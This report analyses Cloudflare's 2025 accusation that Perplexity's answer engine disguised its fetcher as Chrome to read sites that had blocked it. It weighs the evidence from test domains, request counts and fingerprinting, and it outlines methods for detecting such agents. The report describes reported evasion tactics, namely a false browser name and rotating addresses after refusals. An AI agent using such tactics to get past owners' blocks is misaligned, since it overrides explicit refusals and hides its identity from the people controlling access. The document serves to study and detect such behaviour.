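# Cloudflare's 2025 accusation that Perplexity used stealth crawling

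## How websites recognise automated visitors, and what happened in August 2025

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its software to read websites that had blocked it. Perplexity runs an answer engine, which looks up web pages in response to a user's question and writes an answer with links to them. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, reported for Cloudflare that this software first visited a site under its own name and, when the site refused it, returned from other network addresses, identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity, in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), answered that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that opening a page to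 answer a question a person has just asked is not crawling, which means visiting pages on the operator's own initiative, usually to build an index or a dataset.

### One request, from Perplexity to a website

Suppose someone asks Perplexity when a small museum opens on Sundays, and the museum's website uses Cloudflare. Perplexity's software looks up the museum's domain name and gets back an address that belongs to Cloudflare, because the museum routes all its web traffic through Cloudflare's machines. The software connects to that address and sends a few lines of text that specify the page and give some details about the sender. Cloudflare then either refuses the request or passes it to the museum's server, which returns the page.

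One of those lines is the user-agent string, in which a program visiting a website names itself. The sender can write anything in it, and nothing in the exchange checks whether the name is true. When Perplexity's software opens a page for a user, its declared string contains the name Perplexity-User/1.0 and a link to a page about the program. The string that Corral and colleagues attributed to the disguised visits instead contained "Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7" and "Chrome/124.0.0.0", and a person using that version of Chrome on a Mac would send the same line. Known Agents points out in *What is PerplexityBot?*, an entry in a directory of bots, that any bot can claim to be PerplexityBot, so finding that name in a log does not prove that Perplexity visited the site.

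The IP address, the numerical network address from which a request arrives, is much harder to fake. The reply goes back to that address, so a sender who gives a false one never receives the page. The sender can still choose among the addresses it controls, rent more, or send the request through somebody else's machine. Because addresses are hard to fake, operators of well-behaved bots publish theirs. If a visitor gives the name Perplexity-User and comes from an address on Perplexity's published list, the site owner can be fairly sure it is Perplexity's declared agent, meaning one that gives its own name and comes from the addresses its operator has published. Corral and colleagues reported that the disguised visitor used many addresses outside Perplexity's list, but such addresses could belong to almost anyone, including Perplexity on a rented server.

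Cloudflare can also use the IP address to look up the autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network provider or large network behind a group of addresses. Home broadband companies and cloud providers both have ASNs. The sender does not write the ASN into the request and can change it only by sending from a different network, though renting a server from another cloud provider takes a few minutes and little money. Site owners can use one ASN rule to block every address in a network, but this also blocks innocent users. Corral and colleagues saw the disguised requests arrive from several ASNs and interpreted this as an attempt to get around blocks. They may well be right, but a company that simply rents capacity from several providers would leave the same trace. Changes of network are therefore stronger evidence of evasion if they follow a refusal than if they happen all the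 time.

By the summer of 2025, even a residential IP address was no longer good evidence that a visitor was human. Perplexity's browser, Comet, could carry out tasks for its user. TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for dealing with bots, reported in its *State of the AI Bots* for the second quarter of 2025 that Comet appeared to fetch pages through the user's own computer, so the site received a residential IP address and a Chrome user-agent string. Cloud browsers, which developers rent on remote servers and control with software, have a similar effect. TollBit's report for the following quarter described visitors from suppliers such as Browserbase as presenting themselves as standard Chromium, the open-source program on which Chrome is built.

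The remaining method is fingerprinting, which recognises a program by technical traits of its requests rather than by its declared name. Programs differ, for instance, in the order of the details they send and in how they set up an encrypted connection. Corral and colleagues wrote that they had identified the disguised visitor by a combination of machine learning and network signals, but they did not publish the signals. Fingerprinting works well for detecting a program disguised as a person's browser. It is less clearly useful for identifying the company behind the program, because two customers who rent the same kind of cloud browser may leave nearly the same traces.

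### robots.txt and firewall rules

If the museum does not want Perplexity's software on its site, it has two quite different tools. The older one is robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard place on the site, which tells automated visitors which pages they may read. Four lines are enough here:

```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: Perplexity-User
Disallow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a visitor, and the line under it lists what that visitor should not fetch. The single slash covers the whole site. To comply, a program has to fetch the file first, find the lines with its own name and stay away from the pages they list. The file doesn't stop a program that never fetches it from reading every page on the site. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare announcement of July 2026, Lee and Becker likewise say that entries in robots.txt signal the owner's preference and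 do not themselves block anyone. Corral and colleagues accused Perplexity of ignoring such files and of sometimes not fetching them.

A firewall rule blocks requests without relying on the visitor to comply. Cloudflare calls these WAF rules, for "web application firewall", and applies them on its own machines before the request reaches the website. The museum might write one that returns a block page to any visitor whose user-agent string contains "Perplexity-User". Because this rule matches on a name, it stops only visitors that give that name.

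This gap explains the complaints that started the affair. Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules against both of its declared names. They could see the rules working, but told Cloudflare that Perplexity was still accessing their content. The complaints alone prove little, because an answer engine can learn what is on a page from another website that quotes it, or from a copy it made before the block. Corral and colleagues noticed that Perplexity used other websites when it could not open a page. To rule out these explanations, Cloudflare set up new websites that nobody had yet indexed or linked to, and asked Perplexity about them.

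Site owners can also write rules that do not depend on a crawler's name. Some rules use Cloudflare's score of how likely a visitor is to be a bot. Others present a challenge, a small test that a real person's browser passes and most automated programs fail. Corral and colleagues stated that Cloudflare's system had scored all the undeclared traffic as coming from a bot and that none of it could pass a challenge, so customers with either kind of rule were already protected. For everyone else, including free customers, Cloudflare added the undeclared crawler's signature to its ready-made rule against AI crawlers. If that account is right, the disguise could get past a rule that named Perplexity, but not much more.

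### PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User

The robots.txt file above lists two Perplexity agents. PerplexityBot is the crawler, which visits pages in advance to build the search index that Perplexity's assistant draws on, according to the directory Dark Visitors (now called Known Agents). Perplexity-User makes what this report calls a user-requested fetch. When someone asks a question, it may visit a page to help with the answer and to link to that page. In its reply to Cloudflare, Perplexity wrote that its user-driven agents fetch only what a particular request needs, and that it neither stores the material nor trains models on it. A website cannot check that promise, because it cannot see what the recipient does with a page after the server sends it.

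The division is not in dispute. Akamai's *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior*, from another company that carries and protects web traffic, lists PerplexityBot among the search crawlers and Perplexity-User among the programs that fetch single pages in real time. Cloudflare made the same distinction in its traffic statistics for July 2025, where it filed Perplexity-User under "User action". Perplexity-User requests rose and fell with the time of day, as one would expect if people's questions triggered them. About a week later, Corral and colleagues called both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User "declared crawlers". Perplexity based much of its defence on the difference between the two jobs, so calling both programs crawlers was not neutral, whatever the engineers meant by it.

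### Cloudflare's business interest

Cloudflare sells protection from unwanted traffic, and in the summer of 2025 it was turning protection from AI companies into a separate product. It had offered a one-click block on AI crawlers since September 2024, and more than a million customers had switched it on. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default. In practice, it would ask the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, so that owners didn't have to find the setting and opt out. At the same time, it launched Pay Per Crawl, a way for sites to charge crawlers for access.

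Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave the reasoning in the company's *Content Independence Day* (2025). For nearly thirty years, Google had copied web pages and sent readers in return, and sites earned money from those readers through advertising and subscriptions. AI systems copy the pages and answer readers' questions themselves. By Prince's figures, it was 750 times harder for a site to get visitors through OpenAI than through the Google of old, and 30,000 times harder through Anthropic. He proposed that AI companies should pay sites instead.

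A toll of this kind is worth something only if those who do not pay stay out. An AI company that could walk past the barrier would be a threat to the product, and a public demonstration that Cloudflare had caught one was good advertising for it, about five weeks after the launch. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* drew its readers' attention to this interest, and Perplexity made it a main line of attack. It is a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. It doesn't make the observations false, and Perplexity had at least as much at stake, since its product consists of reading other people's pages. (It was also, by its own account, a Cloudflare customer.)

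The interest has since grown to cover software that acts for a user. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would by default block such agents, and crawlers that collect training data, from pages with advertisements. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described another tool, which then had a waiting list, for charging agents per request. It described Cloudflare's role as that of a "toll keeper".

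### The events of August 2025

- Before 4 August: customers complain to Cloudflare that Perplexity still gets at pages from which they have blocked it. Cloudflare confirms that the blocks work against the declared agents and runs its own tests. Corral and colleagues give no dates for any of this.
- Monday 4 August, 13:00 GMT: Cloudflare publishes the accusation. It strikes Perplexity off its list of verified bots, the automated visitors it has checked and vouches for, and starts to block the disguised traffic.
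- Almost certainly the same day: a Perplexity spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, tells the news site TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post is a "sales pitch", that its screenshots "show that no content was accessed", and that the bot it names "isn't even ours". CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers* relays these remarks. To The Verge the company speaks of a "publicity stunt" and of many misunderstandings, as ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'* records.
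- Tuesday 5 August: Perplexity publishes its long reply.

A saved copy of Perplexity's reply is dated 19 July 2024, which cannot be right because that is more than a year before the Cloudflare post it answers. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding 'crawling activity'* reproduces both companies' announcements on the social network X, with Cloudflare's dated 4 August 2025 and Perplexity's dated 5 August. CyberScoop also added a link to the reply on 5 August. The reply may still have been published late in the evening of 4 August in the United States, since the date shown on an X post depends on the viewer's time zone.

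Perplexity's position shifted a little between the two answers. Dwyer had said flatly that the bot was not Perplexity's. In the long reply, Perplexity attributed the disguised traffic to Browserbase, which supplies cloud browsers, but acknowledged that it occasionally used Browserbase for specialised tasks. It did not repeat the claim that no content had been accessed. On the day the reply appeared, the blogger John Gruber objected in Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) that it did not explain why Perplexity would switch to a generic browser name once a site had refused its declared one. That is slightly unfair, because if the traffic belonged to other Browserbase customers, there was no switch to explain. But misattributed traffic would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on Cloudflare's unpublished test sites, which the reply did not address.

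### Three separate questions

Much of the argument that followed ran together three things that need different kinds of evidence.

- Did Perplexity do it? This is a question of fact: whether Perplexity, or a service working for it, sent requests under Chrome's name to sites that had refused its declared agents. Tests and traffic records bear on it, and the merits of AI assistants do not.
- Must software that opens a page because a user asked for it obey robots.txt? Here the facts of August 2025 hardly matter. One could be certain that Perplexity ignored the file and still hold that the file was never meant for visits of this kind.
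- Must such software say who it is? Perplexity's reply argued at length that a user's assistant is not a crawler and had almost nothing to say about names. Yet for the museum the name may matter more than the file. If an assistant disregards robots.txt but arrives as Perplexity-User, the museum can still turn it away with a firewall rule. If it arrives as Chrome, that rule does nothing, and the museum has to guess which of its visitors are people.

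## Cloudflare's test with newly created websites

Cloudflare's engineers set up test websites on several newly bought domains, with names like secretexample.com. According to Corral and colleagues, no search engine had indexed these sites and there was no public way to discover them. Each site had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots from every page, and firewall rules blocking both of Perplexity's declared agents. The engineers then asked Perplexity about the domains, and it gave them detailed information about the sites' content.

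### What each precaution rules out

The new domains are the most important part of Cloudflare's test, because a chatbot can answer from an old copy of a page even after the site blocks bots. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) put invented people and companies on 20 new websites, got search engines to index them, and asked AI chatbots about them after two months. They then took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file refusing all bots. When they asked again one and two weeks later, neither measure had done much to keep the content out of the answers. A detailed answer about an indexed site after a block is therefore not evidence of a fresh visit. There were no old copies of Cloudflare's test sites, so a detailed answer about them required somebody to fetch the page.

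The robots.txt file makes the site owner's wishes clear. *RFC 9309*, the published standard for these files, requires a crawler that finds no rules under its own name to follow the rules addressed to all crawlers. A ban on all crawlers therefore covers Perplexity's crawler whatever name it uses.

The firewall rules were meant to stop Perplexity's two declared agents from fetching the pages. If they worked, any detail in the answers must have come through a visitor with another name. This follows only if the rules were in place before the detailed answers appeared. Corral and colleagues are a little unclear about the order. They describe the robots.txt file and the surprising answers first, and mention the firewall rules only when they discuss the disguised visitor. If some of the early answers came before the rules, Perplexity-User may have fetched those pages under its own name, which would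 show disregard for robots.txt but no disguise.

### The second visitor

With both kinds of refusal in place, the engineers saw Perplexity's declared agent visit and get blocked. They also saw the visitor that identified itself as Chrome on macOS, which they said switched IP addresses in response to the refusals. In one screenshot caption, they wrote that Perplexity did not check for a robots.txt file.

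Hardly anyone knew that the domains existed, so a visitor that arrived just after a question about one of them was probably connected to the question. But timing can mislead even a careful observer, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, found on the day of Cloudflare's post. He asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing assistant, to open a web address he had just created, and logged every request. Just over a minute after ChatGPT's visit, Microsoft's Bingbot requested the same address. The Russian search engine Yandex requested a second address that he tried, and both crawlers requested a third. He checked that the crawlers were genuine and published his conclusion that ChatGPT was leaking addresses to search engines. A reader then asked whether he had turned on Crawler Hints, a Cloudflare feature that tells search engines when a page changes. That feature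 had caused all of the crawlers' visits.

Crawler Hints would not explain Cloudflare's own result, because it brings search engines that identify themselves by name, not an unnamed visitor presenting itself as Chrome. Willison was wrong about the cause despite three repetitions and verified visitor identities, which shows that a visit following a question does not by itself prove that the question caused it.

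The Chrome name is also a poor clue to the visitor's owner. The ChatGPT agent that Willison logged also presented itself as Chrome on macOS, though in a newer version. Another line of the same request gave its system as Linux. A cryptographic signature distinguished the agent by tying the request to OpenAI. Corral and colleagues mention no signature on the requests to their test sites.

### When the answers lost their detail

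The best evidence in Cloudflare's post is how Perplexity's answers changed when the engineers blocked the undeclared visitor as well. Perplexity still answered, but it drew on other sources, including other websites, and its answers were less specific and lacked details from the original page.

The blocking result is stronger evidence than the timing because Perplexity's answers got worse when the engineers blocked the undeclared Chrome visits. If those visits had come from an unrelated company, or if Perplexity had been using a stored copy or guessing from the domain name, blocking them would not have affected what Perplexity knew. Blocking should make the answers worse only if the undeclared visitor was supplying the page's content to Perplexity.

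The inference also fits Perplexity's assurance that its assistant fetches pages when a user asks and keeps no copies. Such a system should be unable to give a page's details once it loses access to the page.

The result does not show whose computer sent the request. Perplexity might have sent it from its own servers or through a cloud browser provider such as Browserbase, and the answers would have worsened equally either way. The difference matters little to a site owner who had refused Perplexity access.

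The comparison of Perplexity's answers before and after the block has two remaining weaknesses. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so if the engineers asked only once or twice, the change from a detailed answer to a vague one could be chance. It is also unclear whether they compared answers about the test domains or about customers' sites. Perplexity reportedly fell back on other websites, but no other website should describe a new domain that nobody has linked to. Either Perplexity found pages about something with a similar name, or this part of the account concerns customers' sites. The comparison would still be useful for a customer's site, though stored copies and quotations elsewhere would make the result less clear.

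### The comparison with ChatGPT

Corral and colleagues ran what they call the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User, the agent that opens pages for ChatGPT's users, fetched the robots.txt file, which disallowed it, and stopped. When they removed that restriction and served a block page instead, the agent stopped again. They saw no other visitor follow under a different name in either case.

Cloudflare presents ChatGPT as an example of good crawling behavior, as does John Gruber. He wrote in Daring Fireball that Perplexity's reply gave the impression that Cloudflare did not understand how modern AI assistants work, even though Cloudflare had cited one as a model of respect for publishers' wishes. Neither mentions that the comparison is also a control for the kind of error that Willison made. If something in Cloudflare's set-up had attracted visitors identifying themselves as Chrome to any new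 domain that someone asked a chatbot about, they should have appeared after the ChatGPT questions too.

The ChatGPT test differed slightly, however, because ChatGPT encountered the two refusals one at a time, while the domains used to test Perplexity had both at once.

Other measurements support part of the ChatGPT result. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), ChatGPT-User had the maximum compliance score, 1.000, when robots.txt closed the whole site. It scored only 0.131 when the file had rules for particular addresses on the site, a case that Cloudflare did not test. Cloudflare had praised ChatGPT for respecting both robots.txt and outright blocks. Between September and November 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) recorded no requests for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User, which fits OpenAI's later position that such rules may not apply to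 visits a user has asked for. ChatGPT-User still gave up after one request when a server refused the page itself.

### "No content was accessed"

CyberScoop reported that Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said Cloudflare's screenshots "show that no content was accessed". If he was right, there is no access to explain.

He may have been partly right. A chatbot asked about a domain called oldtownbakery.com can write a fluent paragraph about bread and opening hours without having seen the site. Readers cannot rule this out from a screenshot of the answer unless they also have the page's text. The answers Cloudflare collected after the second block also came from other sources.

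Corral and colleagues, however, reported that Perplexity gave details of the "exact content" on the restricted sites, and they had written or at least seen the pages. They also reported that later answers lacked such details, a difference that would be odd if the earlier answers had been guesses too. Dwyer did not say which screenshots he meant or what was wrong with them. His general denial on the day of publication is weaker evidence than a specific account from people who could compare the answers with the pages. But that account comes from one side of the dispute, and they could have answered the objection by putting an invented fact on a page and showing that Perplexity repeated it.

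### What the published account leaves out

Corral and colleagues wrote of "multiple" domains but did not say how many, how many questions they asked, or how often the Chrome visitor appeared. Without those numbers, readers can't tell from the words "we observed" whether the refusals triggered the visits. Suppose Perplexity routinely sent one question in a hundred through a cloud browser, whatever the website had done. If the engineers asked three independent questions and saw such a visit each time, the chance of that happening by routine would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and they could be confident that the refusals had triggered the visits. If they instead asked 300 questions and saw three such visits, that is the number the routine would produce on average.

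Cloudflare did not publish raw logs either. Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had "obfuscated their methodology" and declined to answer its questions, and that the post's diagram of Perplexity's workflow looked nothing like the real one. The complaint about methodology is partly fair. The post describes the test domains only as "similar to" two made-up names, and if Cloudflare also withheld the real names from Perplexity, the company could not look up its own requests to those sites. The complaint about the diagram is weaker because Perplexity did not say what its system does when a site refuses the first request.

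Every visit in the test also followed a question from a tester. The experiment therefore detected user-requested fetches but could not have detected Perplexity collecting pages in bulk for an index. To look for that, the engineers would have needed domains that other sites linked to but nobody asked about. Corral and colleagues nevertheless called the visitor a "stealth crawler" and wrote that it tried to access content "for scraping". The test is much stronger evidence of stealth than of crawling. The few test sites also cannot show that the 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day that Cloudflare counted elsewhere came from the same source.

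Corral and colleagues wrote that the visitor changed addresses in response to the robots.txt policy and the block, but on a site that has both, nobody can tell which one caused the change. The two may also have interfered with each other, because a firewall rule that covers the whole site also refuses requests for robots.txt. Under the standard by Koster and colleagues, if the server answers such a request with an error code in the 400s, which include the usual code for "forbidden", the crawler may treat the file as unavailable and access anything on the site. (If the error is in the 500s, which indicates a fault on the server, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed to it.) A declared agent that received a "forbidden" error from such a firewall rule would never have seen the refusal in robots.txt, and the standard would not have required it to stay off the site.

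According to Cloudflare's documentation, customers can limit a firewall rule to particular paths, so the engineers could have left robots.txt open to everyone. Corral and colleagues do not say whether they did. Even if robots.txt was blocked, that would not excuse a crawler for returning while identifying itself as Chrome, because the block page was clear enough. But this uncertainty makes the test poor evidence of whether Perplexity's declared agent would have obeyed a robots.txt file it could read.

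### A better test

Separating the two refusals would fix this. A quarter of the test domains would have an open robots.txt file and no firewall rule, a quarter only the robots.txt refusal, a quarter only the firewall rule, and a quarter both. The firewall would let anyone read robots.txt on every domain. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a partial precedent, an experiment in which researchers asked AI assistants to visit two logged websites. One site refused all crawlers in a single line, and the other listed AI crawlers by name.

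Each page would also contain an unguessable code word, different for each visitor. Seiden and colleagues used this method, treating every combination of user-agent string and ASN as a separate visitor and serving each its own set of invented facts. If a chatbot repeated one of these facts, they could tell which visitor had supplied it. They drew each fact from at least a thousand possibilities, so the chance of matching one by luck was about one in a thousand, and of matching two about one in a million. They disregarded any match that rested on a single fact, as well as matches on numbers, because chatbots round numbers and mention dates unprompted. With this method, Cloudflare would not have needed to infer anything from vaguer answers. If Perplexity repeated a word served only to the Chrome visitor, that visitor had supplied the answer.

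The logs are still necessary because they show which visitors came, in what order, and which ones read robots.txt first. But a visit in the log does not prove that the answer used the page. Chen and colleagues changed pages between questions and found that even after OpenAI's software had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were out of date. They also found that services keep copies of pages and errors for half an hour to a day or more. Each trial therefore needs a page that the service has never fetched.

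Chen and colleagues put a different tag in the web address for each service, which let them recognise xAI's fetcher even though it identified itself as Safari or Chrome. They could not tag robots.txt because its address is fixed, so they could not tell whether xAI's fetcher ever requested the file. Using secret domains, as Cloudflare did, solves this problem as long as each domain is used for only one question to one service.

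The table sets out which code word Perplexity's answers should contain on each kind of domain, under three explanations of the Chrome visits.

| robots.txt | Firewall rule against declared agents | Perplexity returns as Chrome after a refusal | Perplexity sends a fixed share of visits as Chrome, refused or not | The Chrome visits are unrelated to Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | Perplexity-User's word | Chrome's word in a fixed share of answers, otherwise Perplexity-User's | Perplexity-User's word |
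| Refuses all | No | Chrome's word if the file triggers the return; Perplexity-User's if it ignores the file | Chrome's word in the same share | Perplexity-User's word if it ignores the file, otherwise none |
| Open | Yes | Chrome's word | Chrome's word in the same share, otherwise none | None |
| Refuses all | Yes | Chrome's word | Chrome's word in the same share, otherwise none | None |

The second row isolates whether a crawler obeys robots.txt, and the third isolates whether it disguises itself. Cloudflare's published test of Perplexity matches only the fourth row, where a robots.txt refusal and a firewall block can produce the same result.

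Anyone could run this test today, but it would measure Perplexity's current behaviour. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change almost as soon as their post appeared. The decisive records for the summer of 2025 already exist in Cloudflare's logs of the test domains and in Perplexity's logs of the requests that it, or a supplier working for it, sent to those domains.

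## Whose traffic it was: the daily request counts

Cloudflare ran its test on a handful of websites that almost nobody else knew about, but it also made a much bigger claim based on its customers' everyday traffic. Corral and colleagues reported that Perplexity-User made 20 to 25 million requests a day under its own name. They attributed another 3 to 6 million a day, made under Chrome's name, to Perplexity. These undeclared requests went to tens of thousands of domains, from several ASNs and from IP addresses that Perplexity did not list as its own. Perplexity said the undeclared requests were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, a supplier of cloud browsers.

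### What the numbers count

Corral and colleagues printed each figure next to a user-agent string but gave no dates and did not explain how they counted. The figures can only cover websites that use Cloudflare. The larger one appears next to Perplexity-User's string, so it probably leaves out PerplexityBot. It may or may not include requests that the websites refused.

The table compares these counts, in millions, with the fewer than 45,000 daily requests that Perplexity said it made through Browserbase.

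| Share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared requests, out of declared and undeclared together | 3 ÷ (3 + 25) = 11% | 6 ÷ (6 + 20) = 23% |
| Perplexity's Browserbase requests, out of the undeclared requests | 0.045 ÷ 6 = 0.75% | 0.045 ÷ 3 = 1.5% |
| Perplexity's Browserbase requests, compared with the declared requests | 0.045 ÷ 25 = 0.18% | 0.045 ÷ 20 = 0.23% |

If Perplexity is right and sent no other undeclared requests, Cloudflare's figure was at least 67 times too high, and perhaps 133 times.

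The number of requests doesn't equal the number of page visits, though, because a browser sends separate requests for a page's text, images, scripts and fonts. A simple fetching program requests only the text. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT-User as such a program, and Perplexity-User may well be another. If each visit under Chrome's name took 30 requests, then 3 to 6 million requests would be 100,000 to 200,000 page visits, or at most 1% of all the visits.

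The two companies may also have counted different things. If Perplexity counted the pages it opened through Browserbase while Cloudflare counted every file, 45,000 pages would produce 3 million requests at 67 files a page, which is a believable number. But Cloudflare would probably have seen only some of those requests, because some files would come from other domains and Perplexity's 45,000 presumably covered the whole web, of which Cloudflare handles about a fifth. Different units could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

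### The Chrome string

Corral and colleagues printed the undeclared visitor's user-agent string, which gave the system as "Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7" and the browser as "Chrome/124.0.0.0". Nearly all of the string is the same for everyone who uses Chrome on a Mac. Google made it uniform on purpose because the older, more detailed strings helped companies track people across websites, as Chrome for Developers' *Prepare for Chrome's user‑agent reduction* explains. According to Chromium's *User-Agent Reduction*, Chrome stopped reporting any macOS version above 10_15_7 in version 90. From version 101 it replaced the detailed part of its own version number with zeros, and from version 107 it sent a fixed text for the operating system and processor. Chrome on a new Mac with an Apple processor therefore still reports an Intel machine running a system from 2020.

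Chrome 124 became the stable version on 16 April 2024 (Chrome for Developers, 2024). Version 139 followed on 5 August 2025 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 139*, 2025), so the current version on the day of Cloudflare's accusation was 138. Chrome normally updates itself, and few people would still have been using a version almost sixteen months old. Millions of requests a day from version 124 therefore seem to have come from automated software. Somebody may have rented out an old browser without updating it, or copied the user-agent line into a program in the spring of 2024 and never changed it. Perplexity or thousands of other companies could have done either.

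The old Chrome version makes it less likely that some of the disputed traffic came from people using Comet, Perplexity's own browser. Comet also sends Chrome strings, as TollBit noted, but Perplexity released it in July 2025, and a new browser would be unlikely to send a version number from the year before.

The word "Macintosh" in the user-agent string is also a small clue. Most cloud servers run Linux, so if the visits came from a cloud browser, somebody had probably replaced its default string with a Mac's to make the visits look ordinary. But the browser's supplier could have made that change once for all its customers.

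### How fingerprinting works, and how it errs

Since anyone can send that line, the attribution to Perplexity rests on fingerprinting. Much of this fingerprinting uses the unencrypted message that a program sends to open an encrypted connection. The message lists the encryption methods and options the program supports, and programs differ in what they list and in what order. Cloudflare can condense the list into a short code, using a common method called JA4, and compare it with the codes of known programs. If a visitor identifies itself as Chrome but its code matches a simple script, it isn't Chrome.

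Engineers can add other traits, such as the order of the lines in a request or the time between requests. They then train a classifier on traffic from known senders and use it to label the rest.

The method is good at recognising software. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six AI agents, three conventional crawlers and some people to their own website, where the visitors had to complete small tasks such as finding a button that appears only under the mouse pointer. A decision tree, which sorts visitors by a series of simple questions about their traits, identified all of them correctly. Fayolle and colleagues tried 12 automated tools, six of them AI agents, on nine protected test servers and could tell all six agents from people and from one another. Tools that tried to hide often became easier to detect, because the disguise introduced inconsistencies.

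These results support Cloudflare's case less than they seem to. The researchers sent the visitors themselves, so they knew who each one was and had a short list of candidates. A company identifying visitors on the open web has no such list. Even in the laboratory, the agents from Google and Anthropic had almost identical network traits, and Kang and colleagues needed mouse movements and key presses to tell them apart. When their classifier had only three requests to work from, its F1 score, which counts both missed and false identifications, was somewhere above 60%. They also cite earlier work showing that encryption fingerprints and applications do not match one to one.

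More importantly, both studies identified products, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would give two companies the same label if they used the same open-source agent. Cloudflare's documentation page *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* likewise describes the codes as a way to identify types of client, such as a browser, a bot or an application. *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, which Bocharov and Martinetti wrote for Cloudflare, says fingerprints help the company work out "what kind of software" is making a request and also feed its machine-learning models. The engineers needed other evidence to identify the company using the software.

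Corral and colleagues do not explain this step. The engineers knew which visits to the test domains had followed a question to Perplexity, so they could have recorded the traits of those visits and searched the rest of Cloudflare's traffic for them. That would work well if only Perplexity's visits had those traits. If the visits came through a shared supplier, the search would also pick up visits from the supplier's other customers.

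### From "isn't even ours" to occasional use

Perplexity says that the visits came through just such a supplier. That was not quite its first answer, which was Jesse Dwyer's remark, relayed by CyberScoop, that the bot "isn't even ours". The later post on X, which TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes, put a number on Perplexity's own occasional use of Browserbase: fewer than 45,000 requests a day, for "highly specialized tasks". (Perplexity had blamed a third party in 2024 as well, when it faced similar complaints.)

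*Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025), an article for the investment firm Contrary, goes too far in treating this as an admission that the bot was Perplexity's, since Perplexity still called the millions of requests unrelated. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* more accurately says that Perplexity was now disputing how much it used third-party crawlers.

The two statements can both be true if Dwyer meant that Browserbase owned and ran the software. But his denial would then be of little use to a website owner, because Perplexity would still be behind any request that Browserbase's browser made on Perplexity's instructions. If he meant that Perplexity had nothing to do with such visits, then acknowledging the 45,000 requests was a retreat from that position.

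It is also unclear how Perplexity knew that the rest of the traffic was Browserbase's. It could check its own use of Browserbase but not other customers' use, and Cloudflare had not published the IP addresses, so the attribution was a guess unless Perplexity had some other link to the traffic. It may have recognised the Chrome string, or found some of its own Browserbase visits in the traffic Cloudflare described. Either would make the explanation more credible, and the second would also confirm that Perplexity was reaching websites through Browserbase.

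Perplexity gave no dates for the 45,000 figure and did not say whether it was an average. The figure covers only Browserbase, so it would leave out requests made through any other supplier or from Perplexity's own unlisted servers.

### How the count could be wrong and the test right

Suppose that Perplexity's software passes a page to Browserbase whenever a website refuses Perplexity-User, and that this happens 45,000 times a day. Cloudflare's engineers ask Perplexity about one of their secret domains. Perplexity-User gets a block page, then a Browserbase browser that identifies itself as Chrome reads the content, and Perplexity gives a detailed answer. When the engineers block the Browserbase browser too, the answer is no longer detailed. Everything in Cloudflare's account of the test would then be correct.

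Now the engineers search the whole network for the same fingerprint and find 3 million requests a day. The fingerprint correctly identifies all of them as Browserbase traffic, but 2,955,000 come from other customers, so attributing the traffic to Perplexity is wrong for 98.5% of the requests.

Cloudflare has since acknowledged the general difficulty through the way it lists bots. Its *Bot Information for Browserbase* lists Browserbase's access type as "intermediary", which means that Browserbase's customers can control what the bot does. On 5 August 2025 Browserbase said it had hundreds of business customers, so a single customer could easily have accounted for only a small part of its traffic.

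Perplexity's reply did not consider this possibility. As quoted by Daring Fireball, the company gave only two explanations: Cloudflare wanted publicity, or it had misattributed millions of requests. Perplexity then treated the error in the count as disqualifying the whole analysis, but the test result does not depend on the count. Even by Perplexity's own figure, up to 45,000 requests a day, or about 16 million a year, may have reached websites under a name other than its own.

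There is also some weak evidence that Browserbase was not the source of all the traffic. Corral and colleagues wrote that none of the undeclared visits they saw could pass Cloudflare's challenges. According to TollBit, some cloud-browser services can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out. If the 3 to 6 million requests had come from the full range of customers of a specialised supplier such as Browserbase, one might expect a few to get through. The evidence is weak because Cloudflare could count only the visitors it recognised, and more skilful ones may have escaped the count.

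### What the parties left unexplained

John Gruber's complaint that Perplexity never explained the false browser name still holds for the 45,000 requests that the company accepted as its own. Someone who controls a browser can usually set its user-agent string, and Perplexity could have asked for one that named it. The company did not say whether it had asked, or whether opening a page that had refused Perplexity-User was one of the "highly specialized tasks", though either answer would have told website owners more than the argument about millions of requests.

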